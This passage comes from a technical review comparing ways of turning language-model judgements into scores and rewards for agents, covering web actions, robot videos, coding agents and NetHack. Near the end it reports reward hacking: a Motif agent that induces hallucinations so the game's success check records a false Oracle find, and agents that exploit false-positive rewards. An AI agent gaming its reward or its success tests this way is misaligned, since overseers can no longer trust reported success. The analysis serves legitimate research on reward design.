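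That test reports how often the expert's action ranks above one wrong action and how often it ranks above all four. The difference can be large. If a judge is right about 90% of pairs and its errors are independent, it ranks the expert's action above all four wrong ones only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time. Errors on the same step are probably correlated, so the true figure should be higher, but accuracy on pairs still overstates how often the judge picks the expert's action from all five.

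A score for the next action also leaves out whether the agent can undo it. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent return to earlier pages and try other promising actions. On a version of WebArena-lite with 155 tasks, this lowered the success rate from 54.8% to 51.6%, a difference of five tasks. The rate rose to 58.7% when the agent also considered the type of action and the stage of the search, for example by postponing irreversible steps. Checking that an earlier page had not changed before returning to it raised the rate to 60.0%.

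### Scoring a robot's progress from video

Robot recordings seldom include alternative actions for each moment, so *TOPReward* tests whether the score rises as a robot carries out its task. The model receives a successful recording up to a certain point, and the score is log P(True) for the statement that the video shows the completed task. The researchers repeat this for several points, then calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the scores and their order in time. The correlation is 1 if the score rises from each point to the next.

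They compared this with Generative Value Learning (GVL), an earlier method based on written scores. GVL shows the model frames from the recording in shuffled order and asks it to write a progress value for each. The table gives the rank correlations for 497 recordings in ManiRewardBench, the researchers' own collection, and for 33 datasets from the public collection Open X-Embodiment, with 20 recordings from each:

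| Model | ManiRewardBench, written | ManiRewardBench, log P(True) | Open X-Embodiment, written | Open X-Embodiment, log P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.316 | 0.942 | 0.218 | 0.874 |
| Molmo2-8B | −0.003 | 0.619 | −0.019 | 0.525 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 0.572 | 0.430 |

With Qwen, log P(True) did better than the written values on all 33 public datasets. With Gemini, the written values did better on 24 of the 33 and on all four robot platforms in ManiRewardBench.

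The written values from the smaller models were very inaccurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's average error was 0.39 on ManiRewardBench, and *Large Reward Models* (2026) found a similar error, 0.378, for the same model in a different test. If progress rises evenly from 0 to 1, always writing 0.5 gives an average error of 0.25. Molmo's average error was 0.51 and its correlation was about 0, roughly as if it had written 0 for nearly every frame.

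*TOPReward* attributes these failures to the difficulty of writing numbers and following the required format, not of understanding the video. The success of log P(True) with the same models supports this. But GVL differs from *TOPReward* in more than the scoring method. GVL shuffles the frames, which hides the order of events, and the model has to compare all of them and write many numbers in a single reply. With log P(True), the frames are in order and the model makes only one judgement per query. A cleaner comparison would be to have the model write a percentage for the same video up to the same point.

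Each video in the test is longer than the one before, so a score that depended only on length would also get a perfect correlation. The drop in log P(True) when the prompt named the wrong task, described earlier, is evidence that the score doesn't depend only on length.

A further test used complete recordings of 20 tasks. The researchers scored each recording with all 20 instructions, then rescaled the scores to add up to 1 for each recording and for each instruction. If the instruction made no difference, matching pairs of recording and instruction would average 0.05. They averaged 0.42 with Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.15 for the trained reward model from *Robometer* (2026). The score therefore depends strongly on the instruction, although length may still help it within a single recording.

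A model can produce fewer distinct values and still order them better. In *ProcVLM* (2026), a model trained to write progress as text produced coarser values than *Robometer*, which has a separate component for outputting numbers, but it put the moments within a recording in a better order.

### Prompt format and the choice of token

Adding the usual chat format to the prompt, with the same question and video, reduced Qwen's average rank correlation on three robot platforms from 0.945 to 0.500, and Molmo's from 0.652 to 0.523. *TOPReward* suggests that Gemini may have done poorly with log P(True) because its interface requires the chat format.

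This is probably only part of the explanation. On one platform, a single-arm robot, Qwen's log P(True) reached 0.70 even in chat format, compared with 0.54 for its written values. Gemini also writes much better progress values than Qwen, so another method had less room to improve on them.

*TOPReward*'s other token-based score, the likelihood of the instruction's wording, did worse than log P(True), though the paper gives no figures for it. The suggested reason is that an object's name becomes likely as soon as the object is visible. Length and surface-form competition are less likely explanations, since the instruction's wording stays the same throughout a recording.

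The researchers chose "True" because it best separated successes from failures, which required recordings with known outcomes. Testing a score on the same recordings used to choose its token makes the score look slightly better than it is.

### Detecting success and weighting demonstrations

An agent also needs to know whether an attempt succeeded. The researchers tested the combination of log-odds described earlier on recordings of 150 successful and 129 failed attempts. The AUC was 0.939 with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.965 with Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 0.930 for *Robometer*, which was trained for this purpose. GVL reached only 0.728, but it scored each attempt by the rank correlation between written progress estimates and time, so its result does not show how well a model would do if asked to write the probability of success directly.

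The combined score is also harder to use during training than log P(True) alone, because the researchers put its two parts on a common scale before adding them, using the mean and standard deviation over all the recordings in the test. Scoring a single new attempt during training would require these values from earlier attempts.

In a final experiment, the researchers used log P(True) to train a robot arm by imitation, in which a policy learns to copy demonstrations. They collected 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks and gave each step a weight:

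weight = the smaller of exp(0.2 × (new score − previous score)) and 2

If log P(True) rises by 1, the step gets a weight of 1.22, and if it falls by 1, the weight is 0.82. The policy therefore copies steps that seem to bring progress more closely than the others. The table gives results from ten trials per task, with partial credit for completed subtasks:

| Task | Ordinary imitation | Weighted imitation |
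|---|---|---|
| Place toy car in box | 2 | 3 |
| Stack red cube on green cube | 1 | 2.33 |
| Put pen into cup | 5.67 | 6.33 |
| Place doll in box | 7 | 10 |
| Pick up cube | 7 | 10 |
| Put cube in cup | 6 | 9 |

Weighting helped on every task, but ten trials are few, and some of the differences are small. The comparison also includes no weights based on written progress values, so it shows that log P(True) is useful for selecting steps to copy, but not that it works better than a written score.

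### High correlation and poor choices

A judge's scores can correlate highly with the true values even when they rank the available actions wrongly. Suppose a judge scores two actions in a working kitchen at 0.9 and 0.8, and two in a kitchen with no electricity at 0.3 and 0.2. If the true values are 0.8 and 0.9 in the first kitchen and 0.2 and 0.3 in the second, the correlation over all four actions is 0.95. The scores are correctly higher in the working kitchen, but in both kitchens the worse action gets the higher score.

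Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a less extreme version of this problem with chatbot responses. GPT-5 graded four responses to each of 5,000 prompts, one at a time, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. To measure how well the judge compared responses to the same prompt, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores and recalculated the correlation, which fell to 0.27.

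The practical measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (value of judge's choice − value of random choice) / (value of best choice − value of random choice)

GPT-5's recovery was only 21%, and it chose the best response 31.6% of the time. Differences between prompts accounted for most of the variation in the scores (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference), so the overall correlation mainly measured whether the judge could tell which prompts generally had good responses.

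Easy comparisons can also hide the weakness. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although the judge had become no better at comparing the original responses. Top-1 accuracy on web actions has the same limitation because it depends on how plausible the four wrong actions are.

The choice of judge can make a large difference. On a smaller sample of 500 prompts, the newer GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and a recovery of 69%, compared with 0.23 and 19% for Llama-3.3-70B. All five judges tested on this sample had a lower correlation within prompts than overall.

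### How much of the problem is ties

GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades on the 100-point scale, so 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. In a sample of 500 prompts, 99% had more than one response with the highest grade, which made the final choice partly random.

Averaging five grades for each response reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. But accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so many of the judge's errors had causes other than ties. Grading every response once, then regrading only the top two when their grades were close, raised accuracy to 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

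Asking for a direct comparison helped more in one test and did harm in another. In the first, GPT-5 tied 60% of 7,000 pairs when it graded the responses separately and 4% when it compared them, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. Where the separate grades tied but the reference scores differed, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often detect differences that its grades did not show.

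In the other test, the judge chose the best of four responses by comparing all six pairs. Recovery fell from 80% with separate grades to 69% with comparisons for GPT-5, and from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini. These samples had only 40 and 100 prompts, but the drops are a reason to test the method with the number of actions the agent will face.

Recalibrating the grades did not improve the choices. Landesberg applied a monotone correction to all five judges. The correction raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by about 0.3 percentage points.

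A more flexible correction that also used response length raised the overall correlation by 38% and recovery by 2.6 points, but agreement with the reference on which of two responses was better fell by 3.7 points. Length broke ties, but often in favour of the worse response.

### Expected and most likely grades as rankers

If token probabilities are available, the expected score can break ties without extra calls, as *TrustJudge* (2025) also points out.

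Wang and colleagues' results suggest that resolving ties accounts for nearly all of the improvement. They counted a tie as half right, so replacing GPT-4o's ties (17% of pairs) with choices that are right 72% of the time should raise accuracy by about 3.7 percentage points. Accuracy actually rose by 4.0 points, from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives an increase of 6.7 points, and accuracy rose by 7.1, from 72.2% to 79.3%.

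Rounding the expected score to a whole number brings back many of the ties. On a nine-point scale, it reduced accuracy to 85.2% for GPT-4o and 75.0% for Llama. On a 99-point scale, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 86.7% to 86.5%. Using the most likely grade as the score was no more accurate on the finer scale.

Comparing two texts in both orders can also produce ties if the judge favours whichever text comes first. With one prompt that allowed the answers "better", "equal" and "worse", Llama was right 56.7% of the time when the researchers took the most likely answer for each order and then averaged the two. Its accuracy rose to 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities before taking the most likely answer. The judge's preference for the better text in one order was often stronger than its mistaken preference in the other.

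Token probabilities lose their accuracy advantage when ties are rare. When GPT-4o ranked a whole list of texts at once, using the probabilities changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point in either direction. The probabilities still indicated the model's confidence better, with a lower squared error on all three datasets.

Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that scores based on the full distribution usually ranked texts better than the most likely grade did. The best scale range varied with the judge and the dataset, so a designer has to choose it by testing. These studies used texts; the closest test on agent actions is the comparison of labels and probabilities for Web-Shepherd.

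### Which score ranked better

In the table, accuracy and recovery are in percent, and correlations are between −1 and 1.

| Better score | Weaker score | Task and judge | Result | What the comparison left uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probabilities, one reply | Labels, one reply | Web actions, Web-Shepherd 3B and 8B | Accuracy 77.0 against 60.7 (3B), 79.2 against 67.4 (8B) | Special training of the judge; how plausible the wrong actions were |
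| Label probabilities, one reply | Labels, five replies | Web actions, Web-Shepherd 3B | Accuracy 77.0 against 75.2 | Number of written assessments |
| Labels, five replies | Label probabilities, one reply | Web actions, Web-Shepherd 8B | Accuracy 82.9 against 79.2 | Number of written assessments |
| Log P(True) | Written progress | Robot videos (ManiRewardBench), Qwen3-VL-8B | Correlation 0.942 against 0.316 | Order of frames; number of judgements per query |
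| Written progress | Log P(True) | Robot videos (Open X-Embodiment), Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correlation 0.572 against 0.430 | Order of frames; number of judgements per query; effect of the required chat format |
| Log P(True) | Likelihood of the instruction | Robot videos, *TOPReward* | No figures | Wording of the prompt |
| Expected grade | Most likely grade | Pairs of texts, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy 88.0 against 84.0 (GPT-4o), 79.3 against 72.2 (Llama) | Whether the result applies to actions |
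| Direct comparison | Separate written grades | Pairs of chatbot responses, GPT-5 | Recovery 61 against 21 | Some very easy pairs; whether the result applies to actions |
| Separate written grades | Six direct comparisons | Best of four chatbot responses, GPT-5 | Recovery 80 against 69 | Only 40 prompts; number of calls |

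## Training experiments: what agents learned from each kind of score

A judge that ranks recorded behaviour well can still be a bad source of reward. The clearest evidence comes from coding agents, which read a bug report, edit the code over many steps and submit a patch. Automated tests can check the patch, but they give only a pass or fail and are sometimes wrong. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) therefore trained language models to judge the attempts and used their scores as rewards.

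### Two judges that selected equally well

The judge reads the full record of an attempt, including the patch, and answers whether the agent resolved the request. The score is P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)). Shum and colleagues trained the judge to predict the correct verdict token, using test results as labels, so its scores may be better than those of a model that was only prompted.

Two early judges, A and B, were about equally good at picking the best of several attempts at each task. Selecting with A raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 percentage points, and selecting with B raised it by 4.5. When the scores were used as rewards, the agent improved smoothly with A's, but training with B's became unstable and collapsed. A's AUC was higher by 0.095, and its expected calibration error was about a third of B's.

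Selection depends only on which attempt gets the highest score, while reinforcement learning uses all the scores. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and the training algorithm normalizes rewards within the group, as the one in these experiments does. Two hypothetical judges could then produce the following scores and advantages:

| | Success 1 | Success 2 | Failure 1 | Failure 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
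| First judge's score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Advantage | 1.13 | 0.85 | −0.85 | −1.13 |
| Second judge's score | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Advantage | 1.50 | −1.27 | 0.12 | −0.35 |

Both judges would select the same successful attempt. But training on the second judge's scores discourages the other successful attempt more than either failed one, and slightly encourages one of the failures.

The experiment doesn't show whether B failed because of its ranking or its calibration, since A was better at both. The judges' training data also differed. Each judge was trained on 20,000 examples, but A's contained two successes for every failure and came from several agents and datasets. B's contained four failures for every success and came from a single dataset, and all the attempts were by Claude rather than the models B later judged.

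Ranking is a more likely cause than miscalibration, because group normalization can remove much of a judge's miscalibration before it reaches the agent but can't correct a wrong ranking. In a sample of eight tasks with 32 attempts each, A mostly gave high scores to successes and low scores to failures, while B's scores for the two overlapped.

Another of Shum and colleagues' experiments shows how the two properties could be separated. They trained judges on different ratios of successes to failures and tested them on attempts by two versions of Qwen3-Coder, Flash and the stronger Max:

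| Successes to failures in training | AUC, Flash | ECE, Flash | AUC, Max | ECE, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 0.755 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 0.734 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 0.736 | 0.371 |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 0.738 | 0.541 |

Calibration varied enormously here, while the AUC hardly changed. A likely reason is that training a judge mostly on failures biases it toward predicting failure, so its scores are too low, especially for the stronger model. Training one agent on the 1:1 judge's scores and another on the 1:2 judge's would come close to isolating the effect of calibration, but Shum and colleagues did not do this. They also did not apply Platt scaling to B's scores, which would isolate the effect better because it improves calibration without changing the ranking.

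Their AUC also has the weakness that Landesberg found in overall correlations. It pools attempts from all 500 test tasks, so a judge can do well just by recognizing easy tasks. On Flash's attempts, an older judge had almost the same AUC as the final SWE-RM judge (0.776 and 0.783). But when each judge chose among 32 attempts, the older one solved 51.2% of tasks and SWE-RM solved 62.0%. The older judge's result was about the same as that of a single attempt. The older judge could also read much less text, which may have left many long attempts without a score.

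### Combining the score with test results

For the main experiment, Shum and colleagues trained the final judge on about 100,000 attempts and added its score to a reward based on tests:

- score + 1 if the patch passes the tests
- score + 0 if the agent finishes but the patch fails
- score − 0.5 if the agent doesn't finish

A passing patch earns at least 1 and a failing patch at most 1, so the judge can't raise a failure above a success. The judge's score mainly distinguishes between attempts with the same test result. If all 16 attempts at a task finish and fail, that score is the only difference between their rewards, and group normalization gives it full weight. The researchers removed tasks that were too hard or too easy, which makes such groups less common.

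The agent trained on the combined reward solved 54.8% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt each, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on tests alone. The gap is 15 tasks, so chance may explain part of it, but the combined reward also did best on four other sets of tasks. The table gives the percentages of tasks solved:

| Source of reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
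|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Judge only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated judge | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The agent trained only on the judge's score learned quickly at first but improved less later. Shum and colleagues suggest that errors in the score limited the agent's progress. But on the four other sets, it did about as well as the agent trained on tests, so a yes/no score can train a capable agent by itself if the judge is good enough.

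The poorly calibrated judge was about as good at selection as the judge it was compared with, but the agent trained with it solved far fewer tasks. Poor calibration was only part of the problem, because the judge also had a lower AUC and only 5,000 training examples.

### What the theory explains

Shum and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why ranking and calibration both matter. Let r be the judge's score for an attempt and c its true outcome, 1 or 0. The gradient of log π(attempt) is the direction in which to change the policy to make that attempt more likely. The actual and ideal updates are:

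actual update = average of r × gradient of log π(attempt)

ideal update = average of c × gradient of log π(attempt)

According to the argument, each measure of the judge corresponds to a difference between these updates. If the top-scoring attempt is a failure, the largest weight goes to the wrong behaviour. If the AUC is low, many failures get more weight than successes. The argument also implies that the two updates are equal on average if the judge is calibrated.

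That last step doesn't follow. A judge that gives every attempt the same score can be perfectly calibrated, but the agent's average update is then zero, because equal rewards don't favor any attempt over another.

Calibration is also not always necessary. After group normalization, scores of 0.52 for every success and 0.51 for every failure give the same advantages as the true outcomes, even though they are badly calibrated. The argument about calibration concerns raw scores, but the experiments used normalized ones.

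The claim that calibration errors always make updates more variable is also wrong. A judge that scores every attempt 0 is miscalibrated whenever some attempts succeed, yet its updates don't vary at all. The theory therefore supports checking how a judge ranks all the attempts, not only its first choice. It gives little support to the idea that calibration alone caused the collapse.

### Written scores and learned preferences

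An earlier comparison tested written scores as rewards. Klissarov and colleagues trained agents in four domains without any of the domains' own rewards:

- MiniWob, a set of small web tasks, from which they chose five hard ones
- Wordle, a word-guessing game
- NetHack, a long and unpredictable dungeon game
- MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm

One method used a score from 0 to 5 that Llama 3 wrote after analysing a text description of the current situation. For MetaWorld, the smaller image model PaliGemma graded pictures instead. In the other main method, a model chose which of two situations showed more progress, and a separate model learned to give scores consistent with these choices.

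Written scores nearly matched learned preferences on MiniWob, where episodes are short and situations vary little, but were far behind on NetHack. Learned preferences were the only method that worked in all four domains. Agents trained on them did about as well as agents trained on human-designed rewards, averaging 89.9 compared with 86.3. For that comparison, the researchers first gave PaliGemma extra training on MetaWorld images.

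This is evidence against using a single written grade in long, varied tasks, but not against written scores in general. The preference method fits one model to many judgements, which averages out some of their noise, whereas each written grade is used individually. The scale is also coarse if the judge writes whole numbers, and the researchers didn't test the expected score. In MetaWorld, the preference prompt asked separately whether each image satisfied the task, so the judge did not compare the images directly.

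In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues used an expected score directly as the reward. This did better than their usual method, which trains a separate model on preferences between pairs of texts. The task was writing text, which doesn't require a long series of actions in an environment. The result shows that a graded score can work without a separate preference model. It doesn't show that grades are better than comparisons, because the direct method also grades every new text afresh, while a preference model can become outdated as the policy changes.

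Neither these experiments nor *TOPReward*'s robot training compared an agent trained on a judge's yes/no scores with one trained on the same judge's written scores.

### Labels, probabilities and rankings in NetHack

Zheng, Henaff and colleagues' NetHack system is called ONI. It collects judgements from a language model while the agent is learning, so it needs no earlier recordings of play. Zheng and colleagues used it to compare three ways of turning judgements of the game's messages into rewards:

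- The lookup method stores each "helpful" or "unhelpful" label and gives messages without a label a reward of 0.
- The classification method trains a small model on the labels, so that it can also judge new messages.
- The ranking method trains a small model on preferences between pairs of messages.

Agents trained with lookup, classification or ranking scores all did much better on tasks with rare rewards than the agent that had only the game's own reward, and that agent never solved these tasks. Classification was slightly but consistently better than lookup. Ranking gave no significant improvement over classification, although it can represent degrees of progress that a label can't. Zheng and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents saw only the earliest part of the game, where the same few messages recur.

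When the agents had no game reward, ranking produced the most experienced characters. Classification was best on the other three measures: gold collected, depth reached and area explored. A scoring method can therefore change what an agent learns to pursue even if it doesn't change overall success.

The researchers also replaced the classifier's 0-or-1 output with its probability that a message was helpful, which made little difference. Each distinct message had only one label, so the classifier's probabilities had moved close to 0 or 1 during training. The result is therefore weak evidence about a language model's own yes/no score. If the judge gave a message a P(Yes) of 0.7, a classifier trained on that probability could learn the uncertainty, which is lost when the message is simply labeled "helpful".

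The choice of examples mattered more than the form of the reward. When the ranking method stored each distinct message only once, the agent failed to learn. The blank message appears very often during play, but it was only one of about 70,000 distinct messages, so it made up a tiny share of the judged pairs. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this made the blank message's reward unreliable. Testing a judge on a list of distinct situations can hide this kind of error, because a mistake about a common situation affects the agent far more often than a mistake about a rare one.

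### Likelihood of a reference answer

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of likelihood as a reward, though it trained language models to answer questions rather than agents to act. After the model wrote out its reasoning for a question, the reward depended on the probability the model then assigned to the reference answer.

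Suppose the reference answer has 100 tokens. After one piece of reasoning each token has a probability of 0.30, and after another 0.33. The probability of the whole answer is about 5 × 10⁻⁵³ in the first case and 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹ in the second. Both are practically zero as rewards. Their natural logarithms differ by 9.5, so a log-probability reward is clearly higher for the second piece of reasoning.

The table gives results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. MATH has short answers that a program can check, while NuminaProof requires long mathematical proofs. Lower perplexity is better.

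| Reward | MATH, most likely answer (% right) | MATH, sampled answer (% right) | MATH, perplexity | NuminaProof, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.87 | – |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.14 | 3.62 |
| Average token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.21 | 3.04 |
| Average log-probability | 43.7 | 34.8 | 2.25 | 3.06 |
| No reward (supervised training without reasoning) | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.63 | 3.04 |

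On short answers, all the rewards led to similar accuracy when the model gave its most likely answer. On proofs, training on the plain probability left the model's perplexity unchanged at 3.62. The training algorithm subtracted the average reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation, so tiny rewards led to tiny updates. Dividing by the standard deviation would have enlarged the differences between rewards, but a single answer could then have dominated its group.

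The log-probability rewards avoided this problem and kept the model from being confidently wrong. A right-or-wrong reward barely distinguishes a probability of 0.01 for the right answer from one of 0, whereas the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The drawback appeared when the model sampled its answers, because it then chose less likely ones more often.

On proofs, training with the log-probability reward shortened Llama's reasoning from 474 tokens to about 9, and the model did no better than with supervised training without reasoning. At the start of training, shorter reasoning tended to make the reference answer more likely, so the reward favoured leaving the reasoning out. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues added a penalty for short reasoning, the model kept reasoning but performed worse.

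These results don't support scoring an agent's actions by the likelihood of their wording. Every piece of reasoning for one question is scored against the same reference answer, so the answer's length and the familiarity of its wording affect all the scores alike. Dividing by length therefore only changes how much each question counts, which explains why the plain and average log-probabilities gave such similar results. But when an agent compares "boil water" with "switch on the electric kettle", the strings differ in length and familiarity, so these effects don't cancel.

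### Rankings in place of probabilities

In *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a judge picks the better of two chatbot responses, and a response's reward is the number of comparisons it wins. Each response is compared with either the other responses to the same request or a fixed set of "anchor" responses written by an earlier model. The paper avoids using the probability of the judge's verdict because reasoning pushes that probability towards 0 or 1.

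The baseline's reward is the probability that the judge prefers a response to a single reference response. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B trained with a judge of the same size. The first two columns are scores on open-ended chat tests, and the third is the percentage of mathematics problems solved.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, judge reasons first | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
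| Probability, judge answers directly | 35.1 | 8.0 | 43.6 |
| Wins over other responses | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| Wins over anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| Wins over anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

Removing the judge's reasoning made little difference in chat, so the baseline had at least one weakness besides probabilities close to 0 and 1. Counting wins helped on all three tests, even without the extra votes.

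But the methods also differ in how many comparisons the judge makes. The baseline uses one comparison per response, and any error goes straight into the reward. Counting wins against eight anchors combines eight judgements and gives nine possible rewards. A fairer test would average the judge's probabilities over the same eight anchors. Without that test, the results show that several comparisons work better than one, but not that counts work better than probabilities.

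Counting wins also ignores how much better one response is than another. Suppose seven of eight responses are almost equally good and the last is terrible. If the judge ranks them consistently, their win counts run from 0 to 7, and group normalization puts the rewards of neighbouring responses 0.44 apart. The trivial difference between the best two then counts as much as the large one at the bottom, although *RRC* argues that win counts reflect differences in quality. Fixed anchors reduce this problem, since the seven good responses could all beat the same anchors and receive equal rewards.

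The method works best for agents when several attempts start from the same situation, such as four attempts at making tea in the same kitchen. If the starting situations differed, the comparisons would mostly reflect which situation was better.

### When the judge rewarded the wrong thing

A better method of extracting scores doesn't help if the judge model prefers the wrong outcome. Klissarov and colleagues found two causes of this problem in NetHack when they asked Llama 3 to encourage exploration. Preferences collected before training stopped being useful once the agent's behaviour changed, and performance collapsed. Performance was equally poor when the reward depended only on the current observation. For example, opening a door is usually progress, but a judge that receives only the latest message can't tell whether the agent has opened the same door ten times.

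The solution was to show the judge pairs of short sequences, ask it to avoid repetition, and collect new preferences during training. A yes/no or written score based on the same single message would have had the same fault, because the missing history caused it.

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier remedy. It trained NetHack agents on a larger language model's preferences between game messages, and divided the reward for each message by N³, where N is the number of times the message had appeared in the episode. The reward therefore fell to an eighth of its original value on the second appearance and a twenty-seventh on the third.

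The messages that Motif's reward models scored highest show why such a limit is useful. When the prompt favoured fighting, the top three included "You hit the newt" and "You miss the newt". When it favoured going deeper into the dungeon, they included "The door resists!", which reports a failed attempt to open a door. The judge linked these messages to the desired activity whether or not the attempt succeeded. Even so, agents killed 150% more monsters with the fighting prompt and descended 17% more often with the dungeon prompt.

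A finer score might rank a hit above a miss, which a "helpful" label can't do. But any positive reward for a failed attempt encourages the agent to repeat it. Rewarding the change in a state's score, as in potential-based shaping, would be more effective, because pulling at a stuck door doesn't change the state and so would earn no reward.

The clearest case of mistaken common sense is Eldrow, a variant of Wordle. In Wordle, colours show which guessed letters are correct, but Klissarov and colleagues changed what the colours meant. The language model's preferences then agreed very poorly with the true value of each position, apparently because it still relied on the usual rules. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored the agreement. None of the four scoring methods would have solved this by itself, since they would all have measured the same mistaken belief. A judge could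 also be very confident in that belief, so a high probability would not mean it was correct.

The robot tasks included a similar failure of perception. On the task of sweeping an object into a hole, the agent trained on PaliGemma's preferences succeeded only 15% of the time. PaliGemma also gave unusually low probabilities to accurate descriptions of the scene, which suggests that it failed to recognize what the images showed. Training PaliGemma on about 100 captioned images greatly improved the agent. Here too, the model's preferences were wrong, so extracting the score differently would have helped little.

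### The agent that hallucinated its goal

Combining two rewards produced a strange failure in *Motif*. The agent received a reward of 50 from the game for finding the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, as well as Motif's reward for sensible play. It reached a success rate of about 30%, although it almost never left the first level.

The agent learned to wait for a monster called a yellow mold, kill it and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations. Other monsters then seemed to keep changing form. If the agent survived without attacking one of them, that monster would eventually look like the Oracle, and the game's software would record a success.

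An agent trained on the game's reward alone never found this trick. Motif's reward taught the survival skills that made it possible, but the fault was in the software's test for success, which a better-calibrated score for the messages would not have corrected. In another experiment, the researchers counted a success only if the agent was not hallucinating, and the agent could still learn the task, though less often.

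A language model could perform a similar check if it received the full screen, which displayed the agent's hallucinating status. Motif's judge received only the game's messages, so asking it a yes/no question such as "Has the agent really reached the Oracle?" would not have helped.

Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also led the agent to go down and look for the real Oracle. But the two prompts gave similar results when the task was to maximize the game score. A prompt that is safe in one task may fail in another. Neither result would be visible from the judge's answers alone.

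### False positives and false negatives

A false positive rewards a failed attempt, and a false negative withholds a reward from a successful one. None of these training experiments varied the two errors separately, so they don't show which is worse.

When selecting one attempt, false positives do more harm than false negatives. If several of 32 attempts succeed, a low score for one of them does no harm as long as another success ranks first, but if a failed attempt ranks first, the task fails. Shum and colleagues found that judges trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could make worse choices as the number of attempts grew, and they attribute such errors to unfamiliar attempts.

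In training, the immediate effects of wrongly passing a failure and wrongly failing a success are more balanced. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and the judge scores successes 1 and failures 0. Group normalization gives each success an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If the judge wrongly scores one failure 1, that attempt's advantage rises to 1.29. If it instead wrongly scores one success 0, that attempt's advantage falls to −0.38. The second error changes the advantage slightly more, by 2.11 compared with 1.87.

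The agent repeats behaviour that earns a reward, so behaviour that the judge wrongly rewards (a false positive) can become more common until every attempt exploits the error. All the rewards in a group of attempts are then equal, so nothing pushes the agent to stop. A false negative makes a successful behaviour rarer, but the agent can still learn another one that the judge rewards. If no such behaviour exists, learning stalls.

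The NetHack results fit this account but are only indirect evidence. ONI's lookup method gives no reward for a helpful message until the message has a label, which is a false negative, yet it usually did almost as well as classification. When Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the labels, the lookup method's success in the Oracle task fell sharply, while the classifier, which could predict the missing labels, did about as well as before. Agents can apparently do well when many rewards are missing, but not when almost all of them are.

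Changing the classifier's threshold should also trade one error for the other, since a higher threshold rejects more messages. It had little effect on success, but most of the classifier's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changed few rewards. The test therefore gives little evidence about which error does more harm.
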